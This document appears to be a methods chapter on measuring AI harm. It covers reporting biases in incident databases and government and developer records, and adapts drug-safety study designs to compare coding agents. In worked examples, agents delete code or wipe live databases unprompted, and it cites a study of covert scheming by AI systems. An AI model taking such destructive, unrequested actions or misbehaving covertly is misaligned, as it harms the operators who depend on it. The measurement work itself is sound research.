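Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an incident and its inclusion in a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that an AI system was involved. Someone must make a record that survives, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The probabilities multiply, so an incident with a 90% chance at each step has a 53% chance of inclusion, and one with a 70% chance at each step has a 12% chance. A shocking chatbot reply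 that spreads on American social media passes these steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never reach a database.

### Databases built from news

Two of the best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Volunteers submit material to the AIID, mainly news articles, and human editors decide what to include. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. The OECD monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident). Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so some of the monitor's larger total comes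 from duplicates.

Both collections depend on what journalists consider news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of covert misbehaviour by AI systems, argues that news coverage favours novel and emotive incidents with measurable harm, such as a death, over technical ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If a famous American chatbot and a little-known foreign one were equally harmful, the famous one would probably have more recorded incidents.

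The probability that an incident is recorded can also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The proposal suggests that under-reporting is the larger effect.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 60 cases, another has 40, and 20 appear on both, then the first list includes half of the cases on the second. If it also includes half of all cases, there were 120. This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor draw on much of the same news, so an incident missing from one is likely to be missing from the other, and the method would underestimate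 the total.

### A check against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days, so researchers can check the news record against these reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID, with 565 reports about them, from July 2014 to February 2025. It compared the AIID's monthly counts with California's collision reports from 2019 onwards.

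The news reports came an average of 170 days after the incidents. The researchers' delay model implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the average. These delays favour new systems in comparisons with older ones, because some of the new systems' incidents have not yet been reported.

However, a time lag did not explain the difference between the two records. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123. Shifting the news record by two months raised it to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

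The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on those of an epidemic, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". They did this separately for each record, and the phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

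A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement arose because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month. The two records also differ in scope, since the AIID includes incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla cars under human supervision. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if journalists covered every collision.

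The records can differ widely, as they did for the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person along the road. Over the next six months, Cruise's collisions in the California record fell almost to zero, while the AIID's incident measure rose by 0.37 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but nothing in the news record would have shown a reader that Cruise had stopped operating its cars.

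Abraham and colleagues turned to expert judgement because their statistical methods could not recover California's phases from the news record, even after correcting for reporting delays. They argue that people who know the industry can supply what the record lacks. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports, excluded Tesla and cases outside California, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They think two of these match major shifts in California's collision counts, apparently the shifts they had dated statistically to December 2021 and August 2023.

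This is weak evidence for expert judgement. The test was not blind, because the researchers had already analysed the California data. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that changes in the number of incidents come from changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that their turning points are changes in deployment, not in risk. An expert who starts from that assumption cannot discover that a system has become more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues say their framework is meant to structure expert judgement, not replace it.

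### Voluntary and mandatory reports

Government reporting systems can record incidents that never make the news. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed such systems in health, transport and digital security in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They warn that voluntary systems may receive too few reports, with too little information, even when the law protects the people who report. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users and other companies report less serious ones voluntarily.

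A duty to report applies only to incidents that a company knows about. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others have to wait for a customer to complain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites federal investigators' findings that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when the investigators contacted it after a month.

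Reporting rules can also change. In June 2025, NHTSA set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes involving automated driving systems, so the number of reported crashes could fall after that date even if the driving did not improve. Companies also do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their vehicles travel, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source.

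Reports of child sexual abuse material are a more extreme example of detection bias. US law requires online companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they find it, but not to search for it. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, and 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services.

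Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse images, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material, and that it had deliberately set its scanner to catch too much, which produced many false positives. The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. As a result, Amazon appeared to have by far the worst problem because it had checked its training data.

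Without Amazon, the total still rose about sixfold, to roughly 400,000. Those reports covered everything from uploading existing abuse images to trying to generate new ones. The form also missed a lot of AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way.

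### Developers' own logs

A developer can grade a random sample of conversations without waiting for anyone to complain. This removes much of the bias that comes from users' and journalists' choices about what to report. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse incident records that developers keep private. The logs also have gaps.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Most of their experiments used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Business customers do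 not share data for training unless they opt in (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*). The resulting misbehaviour rates therefore describe one part of consumer use and give little information about agents that work inside companies, where a mistake may have quite different consequences.

The bias from opting out depends on who opts out. If the missing conversations made up 10% of use and had five times the incident rate of the rest, the true rate would be 1.4 times the logged rate. People might choose a temporary chat because a subject is sensitive, but researchers cannot tell from the remaining logs whether they do. The missing conversations would also distort a comparison of two models if they were more numerous or more dangerous for one model than for the other.

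Logs also leave out what happens after a conversation ends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looked at each conversation separately, so it could not reliably establish whether people acted on the advice they received. People who leave a service after it harms them also disappear from later logs, which can make the service look safer than it was.

Bans also reduce the number of harmful requests in a company's logs. Suppose 100 people would each make ten harmful requests a month. A company that bans each of them after the first request will log 100 requests, while a company that bans nobody will log 1,000. The bans make the first company's service safer, but its model may respond to such requests no better than the other company's. Counts of bans are hard to interpret too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that Anthropic's published numbers of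 banned accounts partly reflect how much the company invests in detection.

### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Since no public source records every incident, Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases mainly to set a lower bound on harm. Their method starts with a monitoring question that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast harm has grown with how fast exposure has grown.

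The analysts rank evidence in four tiers. The best is an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly, followed by an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and then a range from experts. In the fourth tier, where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree, the analysts give no estimate.

Comparing two periods has a real advantage. If the probability of recording is the same in both, it cancels out:

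C₂ / C₁ = (E₂ × r₂ × q) / (E₁ × r₁ × q) = (E₂ × r₂) / (E₁ × r₁)

But q does not cancel if it changes between the periods, for example because journalists become more interested in a subject. The self-harm case shows how much the choice of record matters.

| Measure of chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, self-harm in the US | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
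| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Harm grew either by two-thirds or by a factor of more than 5,000, depending on the row. Six of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025 were individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composites that each covered many people. Nearly all of the increase in harms comes from two of the composites, one based on OpenAI's statement about users with signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a review of harmful chatbot characters.

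The estimates also suggest that such harm rarely enters the AIID. It had two entries for an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations, or less than one per million, which is unsurprising because few bad replies lead to anything a journalist would hear about. Individual cases then tripled while estimated harm rose by only two-thirds, so recording may have become almost twice as likely, although with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Mengesha and colleagues' automated database search tool abstains when either period has fewer than three full matches, so it would not infer a trend from these AIID entries.

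The final classification rests instead on the estimated conversations, which are second-tier evidence. Mengesha and colleagues conclude with medium confidence that use grew while harm per use fell, a pattern they call "Mitigating". Their model gives 59% of the weight to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating", in which use and harm per use both rise.

### What total exposure leaves out

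Dividing by total exposure corrects for the amount of use, but not for the kind of use. With recording included, the formula for the crude rate becomes

C_m / E_m = Σ_x P(x|m) · r_m(x) · q_m(x)

where q_m(x) is the probability of recording an incident in setting x. The observed rate can therefore fall because the system improved, because its work became easier, or because fewer of its incidents reached the record. The last two can also occur together. An operator who moves dangerous conversations to one model may watch that model more closely as well, which would raise its recorded rate twice over.

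The self-harm totals are consistent with no chatbot having improved. Suppose chatbots replied badly in 80% of severe conversations and 20% of milder ones in both years. If there were 2.67 million severe conversations each year, and milder ones rose from 1.33 million to 9.33 million, harmful conversations would total 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, matching the estimates. The harmful share would fall from 60% to 33% only because eight million milder conversations were added.

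In this case there is separate evidence that the models did improve. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's evaluations of successive models that ChatGPT's default model replied badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Dividing by exposure adds nothing to this evidence. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that pooling platforms and age groups may hide differences, and suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for chatbots that play characters.

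Abraham and colleagues' incident rate for self-driving cars has the same weakness, because it divides by all autonomous miles in California. A company that added miles on quiet roads could lower its rate without driving any better. News databases cannot provide rates for each setting because they do not record exposure.

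## Active comparators and new-user designs

Drug-safety researchers can usually count exposure, but they can still be badly wrong, as they were about hormone therapy. This treatment replaces the oestrogen that women's bodies stop making after menopause, and often adds a second hormone, a progestin. In observational studies, where researchers record what patients take without assigning it, women who took hormones had less heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women who took the combined hormones had 0.66 times the heart disease risk of women who did not (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

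In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported a randomised trial of the combined hormones in more than 16,000 women. The risk of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high (1.02 to 1.63) in women assigned to hormones as in those assigned to placebo. According to Ray (2003), in *Evaluating Medication Effects Outside of Clinical Trials*, millions of women had by then probably taken hormones partly to protect their hearts.

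Ray thinks much of the error arose because women who chose hormones were probably healthier to begin with, in ways that many of the studies did not measure. But several of the large studies also included many women who had been taking hormones for years before follow-up began. The risk was highest in the first year of use, so women who had a heart attack soon after starting were already missing from this group.

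Hernán, Alonso and colleagues tested this explanation in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), using data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They treated the data as a sequence of trials. At the start of each trial, they divided eligible women into those starting hormones and those not starting them, and followed both groups from then on. Women who started hormones had 1.42 times the risk of heart disease of those who did not in the first two years (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.20), and 0.96 times the risk over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18).

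The first interval is too wide to prove early harm, but the large apparent benefit is gone. Hernán and colleagues conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement with the trial. The reanalysis still compared women who started hormones with women who took none, so its success is evidence for following people from first use but doesn't test the separate improvement of choosing a better comparison group.

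### The active comparator

Comparing users of a treatment with non-users can introduce confounding by indication, which makes the treatment look worse than it is. *The Active Comparator, New User Study Design in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Lund, Richardson and Stürmer, 2015) also describes the opposite bias, which arises when healthier people are more likely to get the treatment. For example, very frail old people are less likely to get the flu vaccine and more likely to die, and some studies found that vaccination halved deaths from all causes, an implausibly large effect.

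Ray cites analyses of randomised trials in which patients who took their placebo as prescribed had 30% to 60% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease than patients who did not. The pills were inert, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, but adjusting for several likely differences barely changed the result.

Comparisons between company software projects that use a coding agent and projects that use none have the same uncertainty. Companies might adopt agents first in fast-changing projects where things often break, which would make agents look more dangerous than they are, or in well-tested projects where mistakes do little damage, which would make them look safer. Incident rates alone would not show which had happened.

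An active-comparator study compares people using a treatment with people using an alternative for the same purpose at the same time, instead of with non-users. Everyone in the study then had a reason to be treated and was well enough for a doctor to treat them. Lund and colleagues describe a study of statins and deaths within a year among people aged 65 and over. Its estimate changed greatly when the researchers compared new statin users with new users of glaucoma drops instead of with non-users.

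Glaucoma drops don't treat high cholesterol, which makes them what *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) calls an inactive comparator for statins. Such a comparator helps with general differences between patients, such as frailty and how often they see a doctor, but it may leave the bias that comes from the specific reason for taking a statin. A rival cholesterol drug would reduce that bias more, if one existed.

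A good comparator has the same purpose as the system under study, so that people actually choose between the two. The more easily one could replace the other, the less their users are likely to differ in hidden ways. Both must also be available over the same period, because comparing this year's agent with last year's would mix the effect of switching agents with a year's changes in users, tasks and reporting. Every case in the study must have been eligible for either system. If a bank's security rules permit only Agent B, its projects cannot help show what would have happened with Agent A.

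Researchers can partly check a comparator by looking at who starts each option. Lund and colleagues argue that if none of the recorded features predicts the choice well, unrecorded ones plausibly don't either. They illustrate this with a study of whether glargine, a long-acting insulin, raises the risk of cancer. Obesity could have distorted the result, and insurance records do not measure obesity well. The researchers compared new users of glargine with new users of NPH insulin, the second most prescribed long-acting type. In two outside groups of patients whose body mass index was on record, it was virtually identical for the two drugs. The study found no sign of an increased cancer risk, but few patients stayed on their first insulin for more than two years, so it could have missed an effect that takes longer to appear.

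A price difference can bias an otherwise sensible comparison. In the SAVOR-TIMI trial, patients on a new diabetes drug had the same cardiovascular risk as patients on placebo, a ratio of 1.00. When researchers tried to reproduce the trial from insurance records, using an older drug in place of the placebo, they got a ratio of 0.81. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) attribute such errors to comparing expensive new drugs with cheap old ones in data that contain little information about patients' social and economic position. A study comparing an expensive new AI agent with a cheaper older one could go wrong in the same way, because companies that pay for the best agent may also pay for better backups and more careful engineers.

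A study with an active comparator measures whether A is more harmful than B, not whether A is harmful. The painkiller rofecoxib, withdrawn from sale in 2004, illustrates the difference. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, the VIGOR trial found 2.4 times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among patients on naproxen, another painkiller. That ratio alone could mean that rofecoxib causes heart attacks, that naproxen prevents them, or both. The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with placebo and found 1.9 times the risk of cardiovascular events, which meant that rofecoxib itself was harmful.

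Similarly, if two coding agents both deleted files ten times as often as human engineers, a comparison between them would give a ratio of 1. That ratio is useful to a company choosing which of the two to buy, but a company deciding whether to use any agent on its code needs a comparison with engineers doing the same work.

### Starting from first use

A new-user design follows people or organisations from their first use of a system and excludes those already using it. Ray's version for drugs begins with everyone in a defined population who starts the treatment during the study after a minimum period without it, called the washout. Follow-up starts on the day treatment starts, and researchers record each patient's other characteristics just before that day.

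Ray uses a hypothetical group of 100,000 women to show how including existing users affects an estimate. At the start of each of four years, 1,000 of the women begin taking hormones and then continue. In the first year of use, hormones raise the rate of heart disease from 4 to 10 per 1,000 women per year. After that, the rate among women on hormones is 2 per 1,000 per year. Another 10,000 women had already been taking hormones for more than a year when the study began.

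| Women in Ray's example | Years of use | Cases of heart disease | Rate per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, first year | 4,000 | 40 | 10 |
| New users, later years | 6,000 | 12 | 2 |
| All new users | 10,000 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Existing users | 40,000 | 80 | 2 |
| New and existing users together | 50,000 | 132 | 2.6 |
| Women not on hormones | – | – | 4 |

New users have a higher rate than women not on hormones. Adding the existing users halves the users' rate, so hormones appear to protect the heart. Every figure in the table is correct, but the count leaves out the existing users' dangerous first year on hormones because it came before the study began.

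Rates can also fall over time because the users most at risk leave, which epidemiologists call the depletion of susceptibles. Suppose that 1,000 companies start using a coding agent. Of these, 200 have fragile systems, and the agent has a 30% chance of causing serious damage at each of them every month. At each of the other 800, the chance is 1%. Any company that suffers serious damage drops the agent. In the first month, 68 companies suffer serious damage, a rate of 6.8%. By the sixth month, about 794 companies are left, only 34 of them fragile, and the monthly rate is 2.2%, even though the agent has not changed.

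Suppose a rival launches an equally safe agent in that sixth month and attracts the same mix of companies. A comparison of the two agents' current customers will make the new agent look three times as dangerous. Ray describes a suspected case of this in medicine. Women on a newer generation of contraceptive pills had more blood clots than women on older pills. The risk of clots is greatest soon after starting, and the women on the newer pills had started more recently.

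Ray argues that recording how long each person has used the drug isn't enough, because a study that starts late has already lost everyone who stopped after an early injury. But *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference*, which questions a strict rule against existing users, notes that researchers got results consistent with the hormone trial after they sorted existing users by how long they had taken the drugs. Comparing women in their fifth year of use with women in the fifth year of a trial can give a sound answer about the fifth year, since both groups are survivors, but not about the first. A comparison of two AI agents among customers in their sixth month has a further weakness, because if one agent drove away more of the fragile companies early on, its remaining customers will be sturdier than the other's.

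Existing users create another problem, because the treatment may already have changed them. For example, hormones improve cholesterol levels. If researchers adjust for the cholesterol of women who have taken hormones for years, they remove part of the drug's effect, but if they don't, they may leave in a difference that existed before treatment. Measuring cholesterol just before the first dose avoids both problems. A study of coding agents should likewise record a project's permissions and test coverage on the day before the project starts using the agent.

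The length of the washout is a compromise. Drug studies commonly use 6 to 12 months, and Lund and colleagues warn that short washouts count some returning users as new. The insulin study required 19 months. Returning users are a problem if their earlier use has lasting effects, for example if a company lost a database to an agent last year and has since protected its databases.

### The cost, and a design for people who switch

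New-user studies exclude much of the available data. In Ray's example, leaving out existing users discards four-fifths of the years of use and 80 of the 132 cases of heart disease. An active comparator reduces the data further, because the people taking the alternative must also be new to it. Having less data makes estimates less precise, as in the Nurses' Health Study reanalysis, where the interval ran from 0.92 to 2.20. Researchers also need to know the day each person started, which Ray considered a serious obstacle for drug studies based on interviews. Companies that run AI systems can find start dates more easily, because their logs normally include the time of every request.

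When a new drug enters an established market, most of its early users switch from an older one, and a strict new-user study excludes them all. Her and colleagues describe the prevalent new-user design, which includes them by comparing people who switch to the new drug with people who continue on the old one. Researchers match each switcher with someone who had taken the old drug for a similar time and stayed on it. Follow-up starts on the day of the switch for the switcher and at the same point in treatment for the match.

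The question is now whether someone already using B should switch to A, and the answer may differ from that for a first-time user. For coding agents this may be the more practical question, since many companies considering a new agent already have one. But if companies tend to switch after a bad month, the switchers were already doing worse than the stayers before they adopted A, so researchers have to match on recent incidents as well as on length of use. Her and colleagues caution that a careless version of the design brings back the biases that new-user studies were meant to remove.

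### Immortal time

Time zero is the moment at which eligibility, assignment and follow-up all begin. In *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) explain how bias arises when the three don't coincide. Their example is a study of whether daily aspirin improves survival after surgery for colon cancer. If researchers start follow-up one month after surgery but place patients in the aspirin group only once they have filled three prescriptions, which takes a year, nobody in that group can have died during the year, because a patient who died would not have filled the third prescription. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival immortal time, and it would make aspirin appear to save lives even if it had no effect.

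Immortal time arises when operators grant an AI agent wide permissions only after a clean record. Suppose 1,000 code repositories start using an agent with narrow permissions. In each repository, the agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident each quarter, whatever its permissions. After the first quarter, the agent gets wide permissions in the 900 repositories without an incident and keeps narrow permissions in the other 100. At the end of the year, an analyst compares the two groups.

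| How the analyst counts | Quarters of use | Incidents | Incidents per quarter of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories that got wide permissions, whole year | 3,600 | 270 | 7.5% |
| Repositories that never did, whole year | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |
| Time spent under wide permissions | 2,700 | 270 | 10% |
| Time spent under narrow permissions | 1,300 | 130 | 10% |

Counting by repository makes wide permissions look more than four times as safe as narrow ones, because it adds 900 incident-free quarters to the wide group and puts all 100 incidents from the first quarter in the narrow group. Counting each quarter under the permissions in force at the time gives the right answer in this example.

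It does so only because all the repositories were equally risky. In real companies, a repository with a clean first quarter is probably a safer place to work, so time under wide permissions would still look safer than it is. A fairer study would start at the end of the clean quarter, when the operator decides whether to widen permissions, and compare repositories that got wide permissions with equally clean ones that did not. If every operator follows the same rule, there are no equally clean repositories without wide permissions, and researchers cannot answer the question from field data.

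Sometimes an analyst wants to compare two rules, such as widening permissions after 30 clean days or after 90. On the first day, every repository's record fits both. Hernán and colleagues solve this by copying each record and assigning one copy to each rule. If a company widens permissions on day 30, the copy under the 90-day rule leaves the study that day. If the agent deletes a database on day 10, the incident counts against both rules, because they don't differ until day 30. The copies that leave are not a random sample, so the analyst has to give extra weight to similar copies that stay.

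### A target trial for coding agents

All these precautions follow from writing down the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitating it with the available data. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) lists seven parts of such a trial's protocol: who is eligible, which strategies the trial compares, how it assigns them, how long follow-up lasts, what outcome counts, which causal effect the researchers want to estimate, and how they will analyse the data. Comparing long-term users of a drug with people who have never used it cannot imitate such a trial, because no trial could assign anyone to have already been taking a drug for years.

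*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, the TARGET statement by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025), provides a 21-item checklist for reporting these studies. Researchers describe the trial they would like to run alongside what they did with the data, item by item, so that readers can see where the two differ. The statement also advises against calling such a study an "emulated trial", because readers might think it was randomised.

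The protocol below illustrates how researchers could test whether coding agent A causes more destructive actions in company repositories than coding agent B does.

| Part | The trial | The imitation with field data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Repositories where the company could use either agent and has used neither for 90 days | The same, checked in records from before the first task |
| Strategies | Give coding tasks to A, or give them to B | The first agent to receive a task |
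| Assignment | Random, with engineers aware of the result | The company's choice, adjusted for features recorded beforehand |
| Time zero | The day of assignment | The day of the first task |
| Follow-up | 90 days, or until the company closes the repository | The same, including repositories that dropped the agent |
| Outcome | Deleting or overwriting code, data or live systems when the task did not call for it | The same, from logs that do not depend on the agent's vendor |
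| Effect | Being assigned A instead of B, and using A instead of B throughout | The same two effects |
| Analysis | Compare risks between the assigned groups, then adjust for switching | The same, after adjusting for differences at time zero |

A 90-day washout is short by the standards of drug research, but a full year would probably exclude most active repositories and outlast many versions of the agents. Because the agents change, the strategy "use A" has to mean either the version on sale at time zero, with follow-up ending at the next update, or A as its developer keeps changing it.

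The list of repositories has to come from records of first tasks. Vendors' lists of current customers leave out companies that cancelled after an early failure, such as an agent wiping a live database on its first day. The analyst should adjust for anything that might have influenced both the choice of agent and the risk of harm, such as access to live systems, the quality of backups, the size of the project and the engineers' experience. Repositories from the same company also resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred from different companies.

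To avoid detection bias, the outcome should come from logs kept by the repository host or the cloud provider, which would record both agents' actions in the same way. Reviewers who don't know which agent made each deletion should then decide whether the task called for it.

Some companies will switch agents during the 90 days. Counting every incident under the agent first assigned avoids the bias that arises when companies stop using an agent for reasons related to risk, but it can understate the difference between agents. If A causes 40 destructive actions per 100,000 tasks and B causes 20, and half the tasks in the repositories assigned to A end up going to B, the measured ratio will be 1.5 instead of 2. Researchers often accept this kind of error in trials of whether a drug works, because understating a benefit is cautious. Lund and colleagues point out that the same error is not cautious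 in a study of harm, where it understates the risk.

The alternative is to stop counting when a company switches agents. Each group then includes only time on its original agent, but companies may switch because of a near miss, which would leave the repositories with fewer problems in the study. Correcting for this requires a record of what led up to each switch. In the Nurses' Health Study reanalysis, the early risk was 1.42 times as high when women were compared by the treatment they started, and 1.61 times as high after adjustment for whether they kept to it. A study of coding agents should also report both kinds of figure.

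Fallbacks raise the same issue within a single task, since A's safeguards may hand a flagged request to another model. Suppose each agent receives 100,000 tasks, including 5,000 of a kind that A's classifiers flag. Both agents cause 20 destructive actions per 100,000 ordinary tasks. On the flagged kind, B and A's fallback model each cause 200 per 100,000. Each agent has 29 destructive actions when they are counted by assigned agent. When they are counted by answering model, A's rate is 20 per 100,000 and B's is still 29. A looks safer only because the fallback model handled its flagged tasks.

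A buyer still needs the count by assigned agent. A researcher comparing the underlying models, though, could run A's classifiers over B's requests as well and remove the ones they flag, which would leave 20 against 20. This works best for the first request in a session. Later requests depend partly on what the agent has already done, so the classifiers could flag B's sessions for reasons that would not have arisen with A.

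### How often such studies agree with trials

Medical researchers can check these methods against randomized trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 drug trials using records from three US insurance databases (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). The researchers compared new users of each drug with new users of an alternative, matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before looking at the outcomes.

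| Agreement with the trials | All | 16 closer imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

For the last row, Wang and Schneeweiss divided the difference between the two estimates by its standard error and counted an absolute value below 1.96 as agreement. This test can be too easy to pass when the trial is imprecise. The PRONOUNCE trial ended early with a ratio of 1.28 and an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any database result would have counted as agreeing with it.

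The figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that insurance records could plausibly imitate, and they sorted the imitations into closer and looser ones after the fact. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of studies and trials from many research groups, including the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The correlation between study and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. On average the studies neither overestimated nor underestimated the effects found in the trials, but individual results often differed from those of the matching trial.

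Predicting a trial's result before it is known is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the study to fit the result. The RCT-DUPLICATE team predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Six had reported by April 2026, and four of those six predictions differed from the trial's result by no more than chance could explain. For the COBRRA-VTE trial, which the team considered a close match, the database study got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size, with a ratio of 0.67 compared with 0.44 in the trial.

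Wang and Schneeweiss published each estimate before and after matching patients on their recorded characteristics, so their results also show how much the choice of comparator and starting point achieves without further adjustment. Of the 30 trials with a combined result, matching brought the estimate closer to the trial's in 21, took it further away in 8 and made no difference in one. Even new users of two similar drugs can be very different people. For a later trial, SOUL, the unadjusted ratio was 0.54, the adjusted ratio 0.85 and the trial's own result 0.86.

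Many of the failures occurred because the database could not reproduce what the trial did. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance records don't show which drugs patients receive. Others took away a medicine that patients were already using, which doctors rarely do. Unsuitable data can be worse than none. The cancer trial FLAURA found a ratio of 0.80, and a database that passed the team's quality checks gave 0.78. Two other databases failed the checks. One was too small and gave 0.97, and the other failed because of immortal time and gave 2.93.

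A study design should detect harm quickly as well as accurately. Researchers in the rofecoxib study examined how early British patient records could have revealed the drug's danger. When they compared current users with past users, they found an 18% higher risk of major cardiovascular events, which became statistically significant three years after the drug went on sale. Past users are a weak comparison group, since people may stop a painkiller because their health has changed. With a self-controlled design, which compares each patient with themselves at another time, the researchers found an 83% higher risk and detected it after two years. Developers often replace AI models in less than two years, although a popular model can get far more use in a month than most drugs do in a year.

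It is unclear whether any AI safety study has used an active comparator together with a new-user design. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran proposes five practices that healthcare AI could borrow from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reporting, standard terminology, judging whether the AI caused an incident, and telling doctors and patients about known problems. None of these is a method for comparing systems. Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Abraham and colleagues follow new users of one system alongside new users of another.

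A company that tried the design could test it on itself first. The RCT-DUPLICATE team recommends a procedure it calls "benchmark, expand, calibrate". Researchers imitate a trial that already has a result, and measure how far off they are. They then apply the same data and methods to a new question and correct for the same error. In symbols, if θ₁ is the trial's result on a logarithmic scale and θ₁* is the imitation's, then

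θ₁* = θ₁ + ξ₁

where ξ₁ is the error. Suppose a company randomly assigns agents A and B to its internal test projects and finds that A causes 0.80 times as many destructive actions as B. Its analysis of ordinary usage logs from similar projects gives 1.00, which is 1.25 times too high. If the same analysis of its live systems gives 1.20, the corrected ratio is 1.20 / 1.25, or 0.96. (The full method also allows for the statistical uncertainty in each figure.)

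The correction assumes that the error is about the same in both settings, an assumption the team calls untestable. It is easier to accept when the two settings are similar. The team's examples include moving from patients with hip replacements to patients with knee replacements and, as a larger step, to patients who have already had a blood clot. Moving from test projects to live systems is probably also a large step, because companies are likely to choose an agent for live systems much more carefully.

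## Propensity scores and weighting

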